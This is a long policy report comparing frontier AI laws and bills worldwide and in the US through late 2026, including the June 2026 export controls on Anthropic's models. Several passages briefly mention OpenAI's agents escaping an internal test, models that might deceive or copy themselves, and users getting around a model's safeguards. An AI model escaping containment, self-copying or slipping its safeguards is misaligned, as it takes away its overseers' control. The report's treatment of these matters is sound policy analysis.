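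The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This was six days before the original rules would have applied. The EU took eight months to relax the Act, compared with more than three years to pass it. The comparison is a little unfair because moving a date is much simpler than writing a law, but it shows that the EU can legislate quickly when governments agree and have a deadline.

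The same law also tightened some rules. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI products that run on a model from the same company, such as a chatbot sold by the model's developer.

### China

China is the only large jurisdiction outside the United States where developers routinely need official clearance before the public can use a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

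The rules apply to services that can influence public opinion, which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Before launch, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with details of its algorithm. The regulator's provincial office reviews the file, then passes it to Beijing. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

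A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks for the assessment to examine, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which the model must refuse at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

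A chatbot that refused 470 of 500 forbidden questions (94%) would therefore fail. A chatbot that passed that test but refused 30 of 500 harmless questions (6%) would also fail. The limit on unnecessary refusals is meant to stop companies from passing by making their chatbots decline anything about politics.

These tests barely cover catastrophic risk. Under the 2024 standard, companies are supposed to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test or pass mark for any of these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the regulator's standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, discusses loss of control at much greater length, but it is voluntary guidance.

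The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, these rules would not have applied to the test. (Ordinary laws against hacking would.)

China's final 2023 measures on generative AI were softer than the draft. The April version would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. The July version asks companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it states the research exemption more clearly. Few institutions could have blocked the stricter rules, but the government still made concessions to an industry it wanted to grow.

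China does enforce its rules. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that offered generative AI without registering. Most were small services, whereas large developers generally register before launch. China therefore has a working system for deciding which models the public may use, and officials could add tests for weapons or hacking risks by changing the standard, without a new law.

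### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. The president had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the assembly had since impeached him. The act merged nineteen bills, and members had been proposing versions since 2020. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

Most of South Korea's AI act promotes the industry or sets rules for particular uses, but one article covers powerful models. If a system took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets some further criteria, the company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is ten times the European one, so a model that has full duties in Europe can fall outside this article.

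The penalties are very light. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that neglects the safety duty pays it only if it then disobeys an order to correct the violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 13 seconds. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would investigate or fine companies, so nobody can expect a penalty before January 2027. Ministers presented this as time for companies to prepare, but it also delays any evidence on whether the act works.

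Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, three months after the cabinet approved the draft, and it took full effect that September. The law's light requirements help explain the speed. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the state can investigate harmful cases, give advice and publish information, but there are no fines, so the law binds frontier developers in name only. The government thought Japan was falling behind and intended the law to promote AI research and use, so it was not a failed attempt at strict regulation.

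### Britain and Canada

Britain has come closest to building a government institution that is informed about frontier AI, but it has not passed a law regulating the technology. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test frontier models, often before release. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it has no power to demand a model or block a release.

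Before the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, the new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms and did not list a bill. Ministers then delayed legislation more than once, and there was still no law by late 2026. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, had already introduced his own bill to create an AI authority that would coordinate existing regulators. It passed the Lords in May 2024, but the election ended its progress shortly afterward. He reintroduced it in 2025, but bills without government support rarely become law.

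Britain fits the reader's argument poorly. Its officials probably knew more about frontier models than those of any other government outside the United States, and the government had the majority to pass a bill, but it chose to wait.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The minister responsible could have ordered a company to stop offering such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm, and fines for the worst offences could have reached 5% of worldwide revenue. In November 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems.

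The House of Commons never voted on the bill's final text. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before writing it and had left most of the detail to later regulations, and a committee spent months on its privacy half. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended, which cancelled all unfinished government bills. The next government, from the same party, chose not to revive the act, and its AI minister said he wanted less emphasis on regulation. Canada has since put some of its effort into international rules, including a proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders endorsed.

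### Attempts elsewhere

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing, risk management and human oversight. They would have covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. The government's national AI plan, published in December 2025, relied instead on existing laws and a new safety institute.

India briefly went further than any of these countries. In March 2024 its IT ministry advised large platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. The advice had doubtful legal force, but no democracy had come closer to requiring government approval before a model's release. Start-ups and investors objected, and within two weeks the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement.

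Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with extra duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and sent it to the lower house. AI laws have been in force in Kazakhstan since January 2026 and in Vietnam since March 2026, but both mainly classify AI systems by the risk of their use. Authorities have also used older laws against AI companies, as when Italy's privacy regulator suspended ChatGPT in 2023.

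The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Proposed | In force | Binds frontier developers? | Can officials block a release? | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 | Yes, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Not in advance; can demand restriction or withdrawal | Binding requests for information since August 2026; no fines |
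| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Yes, by withholding registration | Registration is routine; action against thousands of products |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 2020 (first versions) | January 2026 | Yes, above 10^26 operations and if other criteria apply | No; can order a violation to stop | None; grace period until at least January 2027 |
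| Japan, AI promotion law | February 2025 | September 2025 | Only a duty to cooperate with government measures | No | No fines exist |
| Britain, frontier AI bill | Promised in July 2024 | Not passed | That was the aim | Undecided | None |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Would have, under proposed amendments | Would have allowed orders to stop offering a system | None |
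| Australia, mandatory guardrails | September 2024 | Dropped in December 2025 | Would have | No approval planned | None |

### Staff and money

These laws depend on the staff who apply them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit overseeing the most advanced models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Politis counts 71 staff when the unit for regulation and compliance is included, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

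The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, is a useful comparison because it also judges complex products from rich companies. It has about 900 staff, 25 times as many as the unit for advanced models. Its 2024 budget was €478 million, roughly nine-tenths of it from fees that drug companies pay.

The staffing gap is smaller relative to workload. The agency recommended 114 medicines for approval in 2024, or about eight staff for each, and it also monitors thousands of medicines already on sale. The AI unit has perhaps a dozen frontier developers to supervise, or about three staff for each. The agency also draws on thousands of specialists from national regulators, and the AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

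Three people can read a company's documents and ask good questions, but they would struggle to repeat its tests on several new models a year. The Commission needs to be able to do this to challenge what a developer reports. A drug regulator also has decades of agreed methods for judging a trial, which the AI Office could not acquire immediately by hiring more people.

Britain's AI Security Institute receives about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, so it is probably better able to test models than the EU's AI Office, but developers can refuse to let it test theirs. Canada gave its own safety institute C$50 million over five years. China's regulator keeps its costs down by making companies test their own models and having provincial offices review the files first. That works when the tests are fixed lists of questions, but would work less well for dangers that only specialists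 know how to test for.

### Proposed, failed, enacted and enforced

Most of the world's governments have never proposed binding rules for frontier developers. The explanation that governments have not tried to regulate fits these countries well, though many of them have no frontier developer and too small a market to influence one. It fits countries such as Israel and the United Arab Emirates less well, since they have AI industries of their own and chose guidance over binding law. Britain is closer to this group than its promises suggest.

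Canada and Australia are the clearest cases of failed proposals. The Canadian bill ran out of time and the Australian government changed its mind, so neither legislature voted the rules down. In both cases, ministers had begun to worry more about falling behind in AI than about its risks. India's permission rule failed within two weeks for a similar reason. A more determined government could have carried on in all three cases, which supports the view that a serious regulator could make a difference. But these governments had all been interested enough to draft something before deciding that the drawbacks were too great.

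The European Union, China and South Korea have enacted binding rules that reach frontier developers, but the laws differ greatly in strength. A Korean fine would be too small to change any large developer's plans, while a European one could exceed a billion dollars. Japan has also enacted a law, but companies cannot be punished for breaking it.

Enforcement is the least common step governments have taken. China enforces its rules every week, mostly against objectionable content. The EU has begun to enforce duties that do cover catastrophic risk, so far only by asking questions. By December, no government outside the United States had punished a frontier developer for creating a risk of catastrophe, although the European Commission was preparing cases that could lead to the first such fine.

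## What has been attempted in the US Congress and the states

CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports. Most AI bills deal with particular uses, such as deepfakes, or with what state agencies may buy. Only one of the 131 laws, California's Senate Bill 53, required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk.

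New York's governor signed another such law in December 2025, after CCIA had published its count, and Illinois followed in July 2026. In early December 2026, only those three states had such a law, and there was no federal one. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills in Congress up to February 2026, lists only one that became law, the Take It Down Act on intimate images.

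Bill counts are a poor measure of effort, because introducing a bill takes a legislator very little work and many states consider near-copies of the same text. Hardly any of the 1,134 bills aimed to regulate frontier AI, so the drop to one doesn't mean that 1,133 attempts to do so failed. The few bills that did have that aim are more informative than the total.

### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost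 of the computation used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Both chambers passed the bill by about three to one. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did several of California's own Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden a governor since around 1980.

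Newsom then asked for the expert study that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener wrote a new bill based mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it, as Senate Bill 53, exactly a year after the veto. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had objected to judging models by size, but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the audits. The largest fine for a first violation involving the $200 million model fell from $20 million to $1 million.

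### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

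The amendments to New York's RAISE Act passed the state senate by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Governor Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

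New York kept a requirement that developers report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California's law, the New York act also creates an office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules, so the state could tighten some requirements without passing a new law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois senate passed Senate Bill 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act, which no other state requires. Because complying mostly means following the developer's own plan, a company that promised little could still pass.

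Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". The laws are similar partly because the same companies helped shape them. Anthropic and OpenAI influenced the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts.

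### A Republican bill in Utah

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a modest bill, House Bill 286. It used the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and placed the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. A large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan.

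The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill went no further, and Fiefia eventually withdrew it. The letter had no legal force, so any effect it had came through party loyalty. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida.

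The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically. In June he won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He will enter the senate in January, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

### The federal drive against state laws

The letter to Utah was part of a longer campaign. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter and narrower version, then abruptly withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That tally exaggerates senators' support for state regulation, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove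 it once the deal had collapsed.

That November, House Republican leaders tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill, according to StateScoop, but this also failed. The president then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that a draft of the order had specifically criticised California's Senate Bill 53 and Colorado's AI Act.

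An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration could only sue, withhold money or persuade. It came closest to winning in Colorado, whose 2024 act regulated uses of AI such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law that mostly requires giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Polis already had reservations when he signed the 2024 act.

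In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling or removed any state's rules for frontier developers.

Only Congress could reliably preempt state AI laws. In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Democrats were unlikely to accept preemption without something in return. The most serious bargain so far came in June.

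### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws, the Institute for Law & AI reports. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities had prompted her to act. On 4 June they and four other representatives from both parties released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

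The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety plan. They would also have had to hire outside verifiers to check every six months whether they followed the plan and whether it was good enough. This goes beyond Illinois, which does not require anyone to judge the plan itself. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would also have let the government order extra checks at any time.

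Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the verifiers. The Biden administration created this office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. No statute establishes it, so a commerce secretary could close it. The draft would have written it into law and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That is ten times the $10 million maximum Congress allowed it in 2024 and slightly more than Britain gives its AI Security Institute, though Congress would still have had to vote the money separately. The draft would also have let the office charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

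In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how the models were used. Trahan's office said the restriction would cover the three states' frontier laws and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Opposition came quickly from both parties. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signatories. Fiefia, who signed, later said "three years is a lifetime in AI". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, said any attempt to restrict states' ability to act was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt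 Some State Laws*.

The draft's length was also a problem. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill.

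### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
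| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; annual outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A licensed verifier judges at least every six months whether safeguards are adequate |

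The federal bill counts spending, so it catches companies that California's law treats lightly. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be "large" under that bill but too small for California's full duties. However, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would still be in the federal bill's lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety plan, because the upper tiers also require revenue.

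The top tier's standard is more demanding in form than anything in the state laws, but it may be less demanding in practice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would accept safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would therefore pass if its expected benefits were above $10 billion. Nobody can calculate the benefits or the risk reliably, so much would depend on the verifiers, whom the developers would choose and pay. The bill would make verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct, but they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe.

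The compute threshold could also become a problem because a commerce official could raise it by regulation but not lower it. The official could exempt models that had become ordinary, but would need a new law to cover a dangerous model that better training methods had brought below the threshold.

The bill's strongest provision would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. A company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section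 Summary* (2026), this would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The provision would therefore limit presidents as well as companies, which a company might want after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June.

The table compares the main state and federal measures. The federal fines accumulate daily, so a company that went 30 days without publishing its safety plan could owe $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $1 million in California.

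| Measure | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Annual, from 2026 | 72 hours | 10% of training computation cost, 30% for repeats | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
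| Illinois SB 315 | Annual, from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Every six months | 15 days | $1 million a day | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual; also six-monthly assessments for the largest | 72 hours | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order; otherwise up to $1 million per violation per day | Not passed by either chamber |

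Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both federal texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

### Trahan's rewrite and the rival bills

The FRONTIER Act's preemption was narrower than the draft's. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could still receive incident reports and sue under the federal law.

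On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that changed this to floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. That standard could be hard to apply. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only from companies earning more than $10 billion, its law would be stricter in one respect and laxer in another, and someone would have to decide whether it counted as more protective.

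Trahan's outline would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. It would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text.

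Other members want much stronger powers. The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to requiring government approval before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine its potential for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default.

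Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. It might therefore not have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents that had just put the subject in the news, because they escaped during an internal test that used an unreleased model.

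Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, which current models arguably already have.

### What changes in January 2027

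Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. By mid-November the act had 11 cosponsors from both parties, a respectable number but far from a majority of the House.

Democrats will then control both chambers, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Trahan will no longer need a Republican partner to get a bill through the House. Lieu, who says he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. Wiener will join the House after winning the San Francisco seat held by Pelosi, who opposed his first bill. He is proposing independently verified federal safety standards and federal fines.

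The majorities make a strict bill easier to pass in the House but probably harder to turn into law. Obernolte offered Democrats binding rules in return for preemption. Democrats now have less reason to accept, but they still need Republican senators and probably the signature of a president whose main request to Congress has been preemption. A deal might combine preemption with stronger protection for children, an idea that Blackburn and the White House were negotiating in 2026. At a conference on 1 December, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, expected some federal movement but questioned how broad it would be.

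States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and full control of six more state governments than before. They could easily copy Illinois, because the text is already written and the largest developers have accepted most of it.

### How much American governments tried

Lawmakers had made at least three attempts besides Senate Bill 53 by autumn 2025, when the LessWrong reader wrote that there had been barely any. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, which the governor vetoed. New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had just introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

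Only three legislatures, out of Congress and the fifty states, have passed a bill that requires frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk. All three did so by wide margins, which suggests that more states could have passed one if more legislators had tried. The process was also short. Newsom signed California's law less than twenty months after Wiener introduced his first bill, and Pritzker signed Illinois's about six weeks after the state senate vote.

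California and New York also provide the best American evidence that determination matters. Both governors had a stronger bill on their desks and could have signed it without being blocked by an opposing party, a court or a Senate rule. If Newsom had signed in 2024, the largest developers would have needed annual audits from 2026. Those who see competition as the real obstacle can reply that he was protecting an industry based in his state, and that a governor more worried about AI might have made the same choice. But Wiener's bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so they could not easily have avoided it by moving.

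The federal record fits the reader's argument less well. Obernolte and Trahan understood the subject, compromised with each other and wrote a detailed bill, but they needed far more allies than a governor does, and the bill did not reach a vote in either chamber before the elections.

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the administration and its allies in Congress tried to restrict state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a letter to Utah and a legislative framework. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor.

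## How fast the US executive has acted when it chose to

A president can restrain a frontier developer without a new law if an existing one grants the power. While Congress had yet to vote on its AI bills, the Trump administration used a 2018 statute to take two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours. President Biden had earlier used a 1950 statute to make developers report on their training runs. These cases are a more direct test than any bill of whether a willing government could move quickly, because the people who made the decisions could also carry them out.

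### Biden's reporting duty

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but it also required companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, who held its trained parameters, and how it performed in adversarial tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, enough in theory to reach 10^26 in under twelve days, also had to report them.

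The duty needed a basis in statute, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents steer industry and demand information from companies for national defence. His critics thought the act was meant for emergencies, not routine reports on a new technology. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start, and by the end of January 2024 the department had begun to require reports. That September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

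The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The duty had existed for less than fifteen months. Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used more than three times the threshold amount of training compute, came out the following month.

The Biden-era voluntary agreements lasted longer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to let government experts test their models survived the change of president, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The companies had their own reasons to keep cooperating, whereas the legal duty depended on a president's signature.

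### June 2026, day by day

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the proposed review of new models from 90 days to 30 and made it voluntary (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). That clause covers only the one section, and a later clause preserves any power a department already has by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

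| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security organisations |
| Friday 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm and has switched off both models for everyone by midnight |
| Monday 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
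| Tuesday 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small approved group |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| Thursday 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

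The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable for 19, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and Mythos has fewer, so Anthropic gave Mythos only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered only foreign persons, meaning roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and a US address would not have settled the matter because foreigners also live in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and under the 2018 statute a person who wilfully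 breaks export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. The exemption of 26 June let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it, including their foreign employees, and also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Officials evidently cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do, which is sensible if most of the danger comes from hostile users.

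### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, according to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy. Much of the government's account came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. By that account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration said it imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the bypass could give people a working cyberweapon. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

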